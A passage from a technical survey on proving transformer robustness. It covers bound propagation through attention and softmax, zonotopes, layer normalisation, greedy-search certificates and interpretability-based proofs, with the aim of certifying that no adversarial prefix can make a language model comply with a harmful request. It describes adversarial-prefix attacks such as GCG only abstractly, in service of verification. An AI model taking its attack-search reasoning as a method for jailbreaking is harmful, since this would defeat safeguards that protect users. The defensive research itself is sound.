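The 2026 competition showed that small vision transformers can be harder to verify than far larger image networks. Much of the difference comes from attention. A ReLU layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights and applies a one-variable function to each result, whereas an attention head multiplies uncertain numbers by each other at three separate steps and combines information from many positions in the text.

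### The steps of an attention head

Let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three fixed matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. These steps are linear, so they cause no difficulty. If the head's vectors have $d$ numbers, the rest of the computation is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{h=1}^{d} q_{ih}\,k_{jh}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

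Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of position $j$ for the query at position $i$, $a_{ij}$ is the resulting attention weight, and $o_i$ is the head's output.

When the tokens of a prefix can vary, queries and keys vary too, so neither factor in $q_{ih}k_{jh}$ is a fixed coefficient. Both operands also vary when the softmax divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials, and when the attention weights multiply the values. The output $o_i$ depends on every position the head can attend to, so one changed token affects all later positions within a single layer, whereas in a feed-forward layer it affects only its own position.

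Attention also involves many products. With 20 positions, GPT-2 small computes about 1.9 million products of a query entry and a key entry, and about as many of an attention weight and a value entry. Each count is more than twice the number of feed-forward neurons across those positions.

### Planes that bound a product

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, introduced the first verification method for transformers. They bound each product between two planes. If $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, then

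$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y .$$

Subtracting the lower bound from $xy$ gives $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$, and neither factor can be negative. Subtracting $xy$ from the upper bound gives $(x - l_x)(u_y - y)$, which is nonnegative for the same reason. Shi and colleagues also prove that no other plane below the surface $z = xy$ leaves a smaller volume between itself and the surface than the lower bound does, and that the same holds for the upper bound among planes above the surface.

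The planes can still be far from the surface. On the square where $x$ and $y$ both range over $[-1, 1]$, the lower plane is $-x - y - 1$ and the upper plane is $x - y + 1$. At the origin they allow any value from −1 to 1, although the product is 0 there. No convex relaxation of a single product can do better. The corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have product −1 and their midpoint is the origin, so a convex set containing both must allow −1 at the origin. The error is 1 in each direction, compared with 0.5 for the ReLU on the same range.

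In GPT-2 small, each head's query and key vectors have 64 entries, so an attention score is a sum of 64 products divided by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. If every entry ranges over $[-1, 1]$, the sum ranges over $[-64, 64]$ and the score over $[-8, 8]$. For two positions with scores in this interval, either attention weight can be anywhere from $1/(1+e^{16})$, about one ten-millionth, to almost 1, so the interval gives almost no information about where the head attends.

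A real prompt usually can't produce the worst value of every entry at once, because the same few tokens determine all of them. This is why verifiers tend to use planes instead of intervals. A plane is linear in $x$ and $y$, so the verifier can replace $x$ and $y$ with their linear bounds in terms of the input, and contributions from the same input can then cancel.

### From scores to weights

Shi and colleagues bound the exponential with one line above and one below. The function is convex, so the chord between the ends of the range lies above it and any tangent lies below it. The exponentials appear in the denominator of the softmax, so their lower bounds have to stay positive. The tangent at a point $t$ is $e^t(s - t + 1)$, which is positive at the lower end $l$ of the range only if $t < l + 1$, so the tangent point has to stay near the lower end however long the range is.

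On $[-8, 8]$, the linear bounds on the exponential are loose. Shi and colleagues' rule puts the tangent point for the lower bound at −7.01, so at a score of 8 the lower bound is 0.014, while the exponential is 2,981. At a score of 0, the upper bound, given by the chord, is about 1,490, while the exponential is 1.

The program adds up these lines to bound the sum of the exponentials, then bounds the reciprocal of that sum with another chord and tangent. It uses the product planes to bound each exponential times the reciprocal, which is the attention weight, and uses them a third time to bound the weights times the values. Each step uses the ranges from the previous step, so any excess width carries over to the next.

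### Forward and backward passes

Bound propagation can run backward or forward. CROWN works backward from the quantity we want to bound, substituting one earlier layer after another until only the input remains. A forward pass starts at the input and computes, for each neuron, upper and lower bounds that are linear functions of the input.

The forward pass usually gives looser bounds than the backward pass. Suppose a neuron $h$ has bounds of 0 and 1, one layer copies it into two places, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0. The backward pass gets this exact result by adding the coefficients +1 and −1 of $h$. The forward pass has only separate bounds for the two copies, so its bounds on the difference are −1 and 1.

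A fully backward pass takes a lot of computation in a transformer because attention links every position to every other. With $m$ sub-layers and $n$ positions, the number of coefficient matrices grows as $m^2n^2$. Shi and colleagues reduce this by using the forward pass inside attention and the backward pass elsewhere. Feed-forward sub-layers keep positions separate, so between attention layers the backward pass needs only matrices that link each position to itself. When it reaches an attention layer, it uses the linear functions stored by the forward pass to write the bounds directly in terms of the input. The number of matrices then grows as $m^2n$.

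On small sentiment classifiers, which label a review as positive or negative, the combined pass took 24 to 27 seconds, compared with 140 to 181 seconds for the fully backward pass and about 13 for the fully forward pass. On Yelp reviews, the combined pass certified robustness to changes in one word's vector of up to 0.866 in Euclidean distance, compared with 0.867 for the backward pass and only 0.576 for the forward pass.

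The saving is largest when few words can change, because the stored functions need a separate block of coefficients for each such word. For example, a prefix of 20 freely chosen tokens needs 20 blocks.

The table shows how the certified radius, the largest change for which the method can prove that the label stays the same, depends on depth. The figures are averages over ten reviews for larger Yelp classifiers and the most sensitive word or pair of words. The interval method carries only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, not linear functions.

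| Layers | One word, interval method | One word, planes | Two words, planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00014 | 0.384 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 0.00000014 | 0.116 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.00000000043 | 0.042 | 0.023 |

The planes are far better than intervals, but the certified radius for one word still falls to about a third of its previous value with each additional layer. If that rate continued, a 12-layer model would have a certified radius of about 0.000002. On film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the radius fell more slowly, from 0.418 with one layer to 0.169 with three. Shi and colleagues left out BERT, a widely used pretrained text model, as "too challenging to be tightly verified with the current technologies".

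### Combining two planes through a ReLU

The lower plane touches the surface $z = xy$ along two edges of the box. A second plane, $u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y$, touches it along the other two. Shi and colleagues' proof shows that each plane leaves the same volume between it and the surface, and they adopted the first. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of the two can be better.

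On the square $[-1, 1]^2$, the two lower planes for the product $xy$ are $P_1 = -x - y - 1$ and $P_2 = x + y - 1$. $P_1$ falls to −3 at (1, 1), and $P_2$ falls to −3 at (−1, −1). Interval arithmetic gives the product's true minimum of −1, so either plane alone gives a worse lower bound over the whole square. The larger of the two planes at each point is a valid bound that never falls below −1, but it has a crease, so it is not a plane. If the program kept both planes for every product, the number of combinations would grow exponentially.

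Liu and colleagues' method, BuFFeT, writes the larger plane with a ReLU:

$$\max(P_1, P_2) = P_1 + \max(0,\, P_2 - P_1) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,P_1 + \alpha\,P_2 .$$

The inequality replaces the ReLU with a line through the origin of slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the same kind of slope that α,β-CROWN tunes in ordinary networks. The result is again a single plane, which is Shi and colleagues' plane when $\alpha = 0$. When $\alpha = 0.5$, the terms in $x$ and $y$ cancel on this square, leaving a constant bound of −1, the true minimum.

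BuFFeT has two versions. One sets each $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. The other uses Adam, a common optimiser for training neural networks, to search for the slopes that give the best bound on the final output. Any permitted choice gives a valid bound, as with Lagrange multipliers.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten sentiment classifiers, five for each of the two review datasets. Each set of five consisted of four ordinary transformers, with one, two, three and six layers, and TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of BERT. They ran 140 verification problems per model, 1,400 in total, each allowing changes to one word's vector. With one layer, the results were close to those of Shi and colleagues' method. With six layers, the certified radius was up to 1.8 times as large with the fixed rule and up to 3.6 times as large with the search. On TinyBERT, it was up to about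 2.7 times as large.

Those figures are for the most favourable tasks. On six-layer SST models, the search took 974 seconds on average to find the largest certifiable radius, compared with 11 for the older method. The fixed rule added little time but sometimes gave a smaller radius than the older method. The search gave a smaller radius in only one case.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope preserves more of the dependencies between quantities. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as the set of points reached from a centre by adding any multiple between −1 and 1 of each of several fixed vectors, called generators. Every neuron's value is then a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables $e_1, e_2, \dots$, one for each generator. Linear layers map a zonotope exactly onto another zonotope.

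The shared variables can tighten the bounds on products. If a query entry and a key entry both equal $e_1$, their product is $e_1^2$, which lies between 0 and 1. The product planes don't account for this dependence and allow −1. If the entries depend on different variables, the bounds don't improve, because $e_1e_2$ ranges from −1 to 1. In both cases the product isn't linear in the variables, so the program must enclose the nonlinear part with a new generator. The number of generators therefore grows from layer to layer unless the program merges some, which loosens the bounds.

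*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) extended the zonotope so that some variables can share a limit on their combined absolute values or squares. Its tool, DeepT, certified average radii 28 times as large as those certified by the previous best method. DeepT also certified classifiers on long texts in which every word may be replaced by any of its synonyms. For the texts it certified, checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

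This synonym problem resembles the claim about prefixes more than a small ball around one word's vector does, because its inputs are real strings and every position can change at once. But a word has a limited number of synonyms, while each position of a prefix can hold any token in the vocabulary.

Depth remains a problem for related methods. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* propagated a variant of the zonotope layer by layer through a four-layer synthetic transformer. For input changes of up to 0.005, the share of certified cases fell to 12.5% at layer 2 and to zero at layer 3. For changes of up to 0.01, it was already zero at layer 2. Replacing all earlier layers with a single linear approximation at the original input avoided this collapse. However, this method estimates the approximation's error from 30 altered inputs, and the true maximum error may be larger than any in that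 sample.

### Curved bounds on the softmax

Bounding each step of the softmax with straight lines gives loose bounds on the whole function, because the errors from each step feed into the next. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead derives curved bounds on the whole function. The lower bounds are convex and the upper bounds are concave, so a convex solver can use them directly.

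The softmax can be split into simpler functions in two ways. The usual way is a sum of exponentials followed by a reciprocal. The other takes the logarithm of the attention weight, which is a concave function of the scores, and then exponentiates it. In both cases, a convex function serves as its own lower bound and a concave function as its own upper bound, so a chord is needed only for the opposite bound.

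A head with two positions shows the difference. Let $u$ be the second score minus the first, with a range of −2 to 2. The first position's weight is then $1/(1 + e^u)$, which equals 0.5 at $u = 0$. The formulas in Wei and colleagues' paper give these upper bounds at that point:

| Method | Upper bound at $u = 0$ |
|---|---|
| Largest weight anywhere in the range | 0.881 |
| Straight lines at every step | 0.912 |
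| Exponential and reciprocal, with curves | 0.790 |
| Logarithm and exponential, with curves | 0.665 |

The straight-line bound is looser than a constant bound. Wei and colleagues prove that the last upper bound in the table is never looser than the one before it, for any number of positions. They prove the corresponding result for the lower bounds only for two positions.

Bound propagation needs linear bounds, so for transformers the method replaces each curved bound with its tangent plane at the middle of the range. This still requires only one linearisation instead of one per step. On a mid-sized attention network for MNIST digits, with pixel changes of 5/256, the share of certified images rose from 30.0% to 71.6%. On the largest network, with changes of 6/256, the share rose from 1.6% to only 11.6%.

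The gain on text was small. For a sentiment transformer trained on film reviews, the best new bound raised the certified share from 26.4% to 28.2% at the largest change tested and made no difference at the two smallest. Liu and colleagues later combined the softmax bounds with BuFFeT on a three-layer text model. At a fixed radius, the softmax bounds alone improved the bound on the model's safety margin by 1.2%, BuFFeT alone by 0.5%, and the two together by 1.6%.

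### The exact optimum over score intervals

All of these methods relax the softmax before considering what the rest of the network does with its outputs. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, reverse the order. When backward propagation reaches an attention head, the later layers have already supplied a coefficient $c_j$ for each attention weight. If the program also has an interval $[\ell_j, u_j]$ for each of the $K$ scores, the remaining problem is

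$$\min_{\ell \le s \le u} \; \frac{\sum_j c_j\, e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

This gives a lower bound on a safety margin. Reversing the signs of the coefficients gives the maximum required for a dual bound on the attack score.

This problem has an exact solution. Write $y_j = e^{s_j}$, so that $y_j$ ranges from $L_j = e^{\ell_j}$ to $U_j = e^{u_j}$. Now hold all the $y$ values fixed except $y_i$. The objective becomes

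$$\frac{c_i\, y_i + A}{y_i + D}, \qquad \text{with derivative} \qquad \frac{c_i D - A}{(y_i + D)^2},$$

where $A$ and $D$ collect the fixed terms. The sign of the derivative doesn't depend on $y_i$, so moving $y_i$ to one end of its range never makes the result worse. Doing this for one score after another leads to a vertex of the box, a point where every score is at an end of its interval. There are $2^K$ vertices, which is too many to check in a long text.

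To reduce the number, let $\rho$ be the minimum. No point of the box gives a value below $\rho$, so multiplying by the positive denominator gives

$$\sum_j (c_j - \rho)\, y_j \ge 0$$

throughout the box, with equality at the minimiser. The minimiser therefore also minimises this linear sum, and each position can be handled separately. If $c_j$ is below $\rho$, $y_j$ takes its upper end, and if $c_j$ is above $\rho$, it takes its lower end. (If the two are equal, either end will do.) Once the program has sorted the coefficients from smallest to largest, the best vertex has the first $m$ scores at their upper ends and the rest at their lower ends, for some $m$ from 0 to $K$. Only $K + 1$ candidates remain, and most of the work is sorting.

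For example, if three positions have coefficients −1, 0 and 2, and every score ranges over $[0, 1]$, then each $y_j$ lies between 1 and $e \approx 2.718$.

| Scores at their upper end | Weighted sum | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1 + 0 + 2) / 3 | 0.333 |
| First | (−$e$ + 0 + 2) / ($e$ + 2) | −0.152 |
| First and second | (−$e$ + 0 + 2) / (2$e$ + 1) | −0.112 |
| All three | (−$e$ + 0 + 2$e$) / (3$e$) | 0.333 |

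The exact minimum is −0.152. Bounding each attention weight separately puts every weight between 0.155 and 0.576. Combining the largest first weight with the smallest third weight then gives a lower bound of −0.576 + 2 × 0.155 ≈ −0.265. If the rest of the network adds 0.2 to the margin, the exact minimum is high enough to prove the property, but this lower bound is too loose.

The combination of weights in this example is impossible because the first weight would have to be 3.7 times the third, and scores that differ by at most 1 can't produce a ratio above 2.718. Requiring the weights to sum to one wouldn't rule it out, because a middle weight of 0.269 satisfies that condition and lies within its range.

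Rezazadeh and Davoodi put this solver into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small image classifiers that use patches of each image as tokens. On a model that tells handwritten zeros from ones using 16 patches, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, the certified share of correctly classified images rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With 49 patches, it rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. Certification was much harder when the task was to tell all ten digits apart, where the share rose from 3.3% to 12.9% for changes of up to 0.02 and from 0.1% to 1.2% for changes of up to 0.03.

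Solving this one problem exactly can certify more cases than a long general search. On 24 trials with a small attention block, the new verifier certified 62.5%, taking about 0.03 seconds per trial. α,β-CROWN, with branching and a limit of 600 seconds per trial, certified 50.0%. But tuned slopes did better on a block with several heads and a residual connection (which adds a layer's input to its output), certifying 41.0% of images at the smaller of two radii, compared with 33.7% for the new verifier.

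Vertex-Softmax gives the tightest lower bound that any sound method can derive from only the coefficients and independent score intervals. Such a bound must hold at every point of the box these intervals define, so it cannot exceed the minimum over the box, which Vertex-Softmax computes exactly. A tighter bound needs other information, such as which scores can be high together or how the scores and values vary together. The verifier also loses tightness by finding the worst case for each query position separately, since there may be no single input that produces all of those worst cases at once.

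In a small test with one query position, Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured the slack that remained after solving the softmax problem exactly. Bounding the values separately from the scores caused about three-quarters of it, and treating the scores as independent caused the rest. In another test, a ReLU layer after the attention added more slack than either of these.

Ataei optimises over whole attention patterns, meaning complete sets of weights for a query, whereas CROWN bounds one operation at a time. The resulting bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN (CROWN with tuned slopes) on every head tested, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. A second bound, based on a convex relaxation of the softmax, has a possible error that shrinks with the square of the score range, so it is most useful for small input changes. A free prefix can make the score ranges very wide, and the error guarantee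 is then weak.

### Layer normalisation

The rescaling step before attention and feed-forward layers causes trouble of its own. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}\,.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the range of $x_i - \mu$ includes zero, Shi and colleagues' linear lower bound on $(x_i - \mu)^2$ is zero. If this happens for every entry, the lower bound on $\sigma$ is only $\sqrt\epsilon$.

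GPT-2 uses $\epsilon = 0.00001$, so $\sigma$ could be as small as 0.0032. If $x_i - \mu$ can reach 1, the relaxation allows a normalised value of about 316. The true limit for a vector of 768 numbers is $\sqrt{767}$, or about 27.7, because a single large entry also increases the standard deviation. The relaxation does not account for this dependence, and the next attention layer then multiplies the inflated values together.

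Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by training models that subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. For one-layer Yelp classifiers this hardly affected accuracy, which was 91.5% compared with 91.7% for standard normalisation. The certified radius for the most sensitive word averaged 55% of the distance to the nearest word that changed the label, compared with about 0.05% for standard normalisation.

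BuFFeT's ordinary transformers also omit the division in layer normalisation, and Rezazadeh and Davoodi's models have no layer normalisation at all. Omitting the division is reasonable when researchers can train a new model, but a certificate for an existing language model has to cover that model's own normalisation. GPT-2 and Llama 3 both divide by a measure of the vector's size.

### Which models the methods have been tried on

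| Method | Models | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | sentiment classifiers, 1–3 layers | vectors of one or two words |
| DeepT | text classifiers | word vectors, or every word to a synonym |
| Wei and colleagues | digit classifiers with attention, one sentiment transformer | all pixels, or the sentence's vectors |
| BuFFeT | sentiment classifiers, 1–6 layers, including TinyBERT | vector of one word |
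| Vertex-Softmax | image classifiers with one attention block | all pixels |

Most of the text models are encoders, which take a whole sentence and output a label. None of these models is a decoder language model, which generates text one token at a time. The arithmetic inside an attention head is the same in both types, so the planes, the softmax bounds and the vertex theorem also apply to decoders. A decoder has fewer pairs of positions to bound, because each position attends only to itself and earlier ones.

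An adversarial prefix comes first in the text, so every later position can attend to it. The tokens of the harmful request are fixed, but their vectors vary with the prefix after the first attention layer, so the verifier has to bound products at all those positions in every layer up to the output.

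## The case for proofs that use a model's own structure

Critics of general verifiers think that ignoring what a network has learned wastes the most useful information. To prove that $x^2 - 2x + 2$ is never below 1, a program could split the number line into small intervals and bound the expression on each. Rewriting the expression as $(x-1)^2 + 1$ proves the same thing without the intervals. The critics hope to find similar shortcuts for language models.

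### When a failed search is a proof

Suppose an attacker may change up to $m$ positions of a text, and each position has one possible replacement. Let $f(S)$ be the largest increase in the attack score that the attacker can get by changing only positions in the set $S$. Since every change is optional, a larger set never makes $f$ smaller. The function is submodular if it also has diminishing returns, meaning that an extra position $p$ helps less when the attacker already controls more positions:

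$$f(S \cup \{p\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{p\}) - f(T) \qquad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } p \notin T.$$

A greedy search adds one position at a time, always the one that raises the score most. Let $S_i$ be its set after $i$ steps and $O$ the best possible set of $m$ positions. Adding all of $O$ to $S_i$ gains at most the sum of what its members would gain one by one, and no member gains more than the next greedy step. Therefore

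$$f(O) \;\le\; f(S_i) + m\,\big[f(S_{i+1}) - f(S_i)\big].$$

So each step closes at least $1/m$ of the remaining distance to the optimum. After $m$ steps, at most $(1 - 1/m)^m$ of the original distance remains. This fraction is less than $1/e$, so the greedy result is at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the optimum.

A failed attack can therefore serve as a certificate. If the unaltered text scores 0 and greedy search reaches 6, no attack within the budget can score above $6/0.632 \approx 9.5$, so the text is safe if the threshold is 10. The final set $S_m$ often gives a tighter bound. The optimum is at most $f(S_m)$ plus the $m$ largest gains still available from single changes. If the budget is five changes and no further change would add more than 0.5, the bound is $6 + 5 \times 0.5 = 8.5$.

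When each position has many possible tokens, the greedy search can choose a position and a token together at each step. If these pairs have diminishing returns and no change lowers the score, a classical theorem guarantees that the search reaches at least half the highest possible score, so if it reaches 6, no prefix can score above 12. For a 20-token prefix and a vocabulary of 128,256, the search needs about 27 million model runs, or 45 minutes at 10,000 runs a second. A failed GCG run would not give the same guarantee, because GCG tries only a sample of the possible changes at each step.

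### Which classifiers have diminishing returns

Lei, Wu and colleagues proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2019) that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general. They then looked for classifiers on which greedy search has a guarantee.

One of their theorems is about a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates an internal state. Here the state is a single number,

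$$h_t = \phi(w\,h_{t-1} + c_t),$$

where $c_t$ depends on the current word, and the output is $y\,h_T$ after the last word. The attack function is submodular if $w$ and $y$ are positive and $\phi$ is non-decreasing and concave. A concave function flattens as its input grows, so a change adds less when other changes have already raised the state. This condition rules out the ReLU, which is convex. The sigmoid and tanh functions are concave only for positive inputs.

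The other theorem is about a convolutional network, which applies a set of filters to windows of neighbouring words, keeps each filter's largest output and adds these up with fixed weights. Lei and colleagues require that

- the windows do not overlap,
- the final weights are not negative,
- the activation function is non-decreasing,
- the network has no dropout or softmax layer, and
- the attacker uses only replacements that never lower a filter's response.

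These conditions are not sufficient. One counterexample has a single window of two words and a single filter that computes $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are 0 for the original words and 1 for the replacements. Changing either word alone gives 0, but changing both gives 1, so the second change helps more than the first. The theorem holds for one-word windows with one replacement per word. With several replacements per word it can fail, because a new change can make the attacker prefer a different replacement elsewhere. The error in the proof is treating a difference between two maxima as a maximum of differences. For one-word windows, greedy search over pairs still has the weaker guarantee of one half.

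Neither theorem covers the classifiers in the paper's experiments, which are a recurrent network with 512 hidden units and a convolutional network with three-word windows.

Two tokens in a transformer can have an effect only in combination. A feed-forward neuron can stay at zero until both are present, like the filter above, and attention can make the effect of one token depend on another. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) reports a measured example from BERT on film reviews. One word change raised the attack score by 0.0024 when added to a small set of changes, but by 0.0281 when added to a larger set that contained the small one. The larger set on its own also scored lower than the smaller one, so more changes can hurt the attacker. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) also gives an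 example where diminishing returns fail, for a BERT model trained on another set of film reviews.

A model qualifies only if the inequality holds for every pair of nested sets. There are exponentially many pairs, so tests that find no counterexample would not be enough, and someone would have to prove the inequality from the model's weights.

### How far a prefix can move one attention head

Since an attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, a prefix can influence the output at a later position only by drawing weight away from the other tokens. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues used this in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) to prove a limit on how much a prefix of $k$ tokens can change a single head's output.

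Take a fixed request of $m$ tokens. Let $o_i$ be the head's output at position $i$ without a prefix, and let $o^*$ be an output that an attacker wants there instead. No prefix of $k$ tokens can produce $o^*$ if

$$\|o_i^{\perp}\| \;>\; k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}\,\sigma_v M_u}{g_i}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma_{\text{key}}\,M_u M_x}{\sqrt d}, \qquad g_i = \sum_{j=1}^m e^{s_{ij}} .$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
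|---|---|
| $o_i^{\perp}$ | the part of $o_i$ perpendicular to $o^*$ |
| $M_u$, $M_x$ | the greatest length of a prefix token's vector and of a request token's vector |
| $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_{\text{key}}$, $\sigma_v$ | the largest factor by which the query, key or value matrix can stretch a vector (its largest singular value) |
| $d$ | the number of entries in a query or key vector |
| $s_{ij}$ | the attention score of request token $j$ for the query at position $i$ |
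| $\alpha$ | an upper limit on the score of any prefix token |

The proof needs only one more quantity. Let $P$ be the sum of the exponentials of the prefix tokens' scores. The softmax gives the prefix a total weight of $P/(g_i+P)$ and leaves $g_i/(g_i+P)$ for the request. The request therefore contributes $o_i$ scaled down by the second fraction. The prefix contributes a vector no longer than $\sigma_v M_u$ times the first. If the sum is exactly $o^*$, the parts perpendicular to $o^*$ must cancel, which requires

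$$\frac{g_i}{g_i+P}\,\|o_i^{\perp}\| \;\le\; \frac{P}{g_i+P}\,\sigma_v M_u .$$

The denominators cancel. No prefix token has a score above $\alpha$, so $P$ is at most $k e^{\alpha}$, and the theorem follows.

The limit grows linearly with $k$ because each token adds at most $e^\alpha$ to $P$. It grows exponentially with the vector lengths because the exponent $\alpha$ contains their product, so doubling the length of every vector quadruples $\alpha$.

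Suppose prefix and request vectors have the same maximum length, and all request tokens have scores of zero, so that $g_i = m$. Since $o_i$ is an average of value vectors, its length is at most $\sigma_v M_x$, and the theorem can rule out an output only if $m > k e^\alpha$. For a 20-token prefix and $\alpha = 1$, the request must have at least 55 tokens. For $\alpha = 8$, the score limit in the earlier GPT-2 example, it needs about 60,000 tokens.

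The theorem also rules out only one exact output at a time, but a certificate must rule out every output that leads the model to comply. The same split gives a more suitable bound. The prefix can move the head's output by at most its share of the attention weight times $\sigma_v M_u + \|o_i\|$, because it replaces that share of the original average with an average over the prefix.

Neither bound applies to a deep model, because $g_i$ and $o_i$ vary with the prefix after the first layer. Each layer also adds the outputs of many heads to its input vector, so several heads together may produce a result that one head cannot. Bhargava and colleagues leave the extension to full transformer blocks as an open problem. Their prompt searches on full models often forced a chosen next token with ten prompt tokens or fewer.

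### Proofs from a model's algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the algorithms that trained networks have learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of a model's learned algorithm to prove how accurate the model is over its entire input domain. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, from different random starts, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, vectors of 32 numbers and no feed-forward network.

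The model learned a simple algorithm in which the head gives larger numbers more weight and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by one raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last token to the output without passing through the head.

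There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run the model on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, 0.9992 on average, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations.

A much shorter proof groups the sequences. Fix the largest number, the last number and a wrong answer. Let $D$ be how much the direct path favours the wrong answer over the right one, and $c_j$ how much copying from position $j$ does so. The model avoids the wrong answer if $\sum_j a_j c_j + D < 0$, where $a_j$ are the attention weights. Multiplying by the denominator of the softmax, as in the Vertex-Softmax argument, turns this into

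$$\sum_j e^{s_j}\,(c_j + D) < 0 .$$

If order doesn't matter, each position has its own term, and the sum is largest when all the free positions hold the number with the largest term. The proof therefore only needs to check "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers. The full proof also accounts for the worst order. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of 0.9531.

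### Pessimal ablation

Gross and colleagues shortened the proofs further by using pessimal ablation to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation. They overwrite the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out, for example with zeros or averages, and check whether the model still works. Pessimal ablation uses the replacement value that does the most harm. If the model's answer is still right, it must also be right with the real value.

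For example, the direct path's contribution depends on the last number, but the proof always uses the most harmful contribution over all 64 possible last numbers. This reduces the computation in that step by a factor of 64, but it can produce an impossible input, in which one last number determines attention and another determines the direct path's contribution. Gross and colleagues call such inputs relaxed sequences. Every real sequence has a relaxed counterpart on which the model does no better, so a guarantee for the relaxed sequences also covers the real ones.

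This is a relaxation, like the triangle or the product planes, but people do most of the optimisation on paper. They prove, for any weights, which few relaxed sequences can be the worst. The program then inserts the weights and checks only those sequences.

As in the forward pass, bounding each part separately misses any cancellation between them. When two parts depend on the same number, Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving that number's average effect from one part to the other before taking each part's worst case. The table shows how much this helps, averaged over the 151 models.

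| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 |
| Same, with a faster bound on the error | $2^{21}$ | 0.316 |

The last two proofs save no work at this size, but their attention step would scale better to a large vocabulary.

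Better explanations of a model lead to better proofs. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace the model's matrix of attention scores with a much simpler one that depends only on the size of each number. Equally long proofs of this kind gave tighter bounds for models whose real matrix was closer to the simple one.

The method also works on longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, the cubic proof certified an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes, whereas brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations. The proof covers every string of 20 tokens, the length of a typical GCG suffix, without replacing the tokens with a continuous set of vectors. However, these models have only one layer and a vocabulary of 64 tokens.

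A bound on accuracy is much weaker than a certificate against attacks. An average bound of 0.9531 leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million four-number inputs unproved, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong. An attacker needs only one failure, and we can't tell from the proof which unproved inputs are failures. An accuracy bound works as a certificate only if it reaches 100%, or if some other method checks the remaining inputs one by one.

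### How unexplained errors multiply

The attention scores in these models come from a product of four matrices. Multiplying them out is one of the steps Gross and colleagues wanted to avoid. Each matrix has a few strong patterns, which the explanation covers, and a remainder that looks like random noise. The proof has to bound how much the product of the four remainders can change the difference between two scores.

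The table gives several bounds on this difference for one of the 151 models. On this scale, raising a number by one changes its score by about 7.

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders and read off the answer | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest row by row | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 |
| Bound row by row without multiplying any matrices | 97 |
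| Multiply the sizes of the four (square root of the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 |

The true difference is too small to make the head give more weight to a smaller number. An error of 43 could outweigh a gap of six between two numbers, and an error of 2,732 could outweigh any gap in the vocabulary, so the 2,732 bound proves nothing.

The last three methods are loose because they allow the worst direction of each remainder to line up with that of the next. In practice, unrelated noise mostly cancels. A proof can use this cancellation only if someone can explain it or the program computes the product, which the shorter proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists, and that this will be a problem in larger networks too.

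They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones that describe typical behaviour. These might estimate average accuracy well, but they would not rule out an adversarial prompt, because attackers search for the atypical inputs on which the noise does line up.

### Attempts on language models

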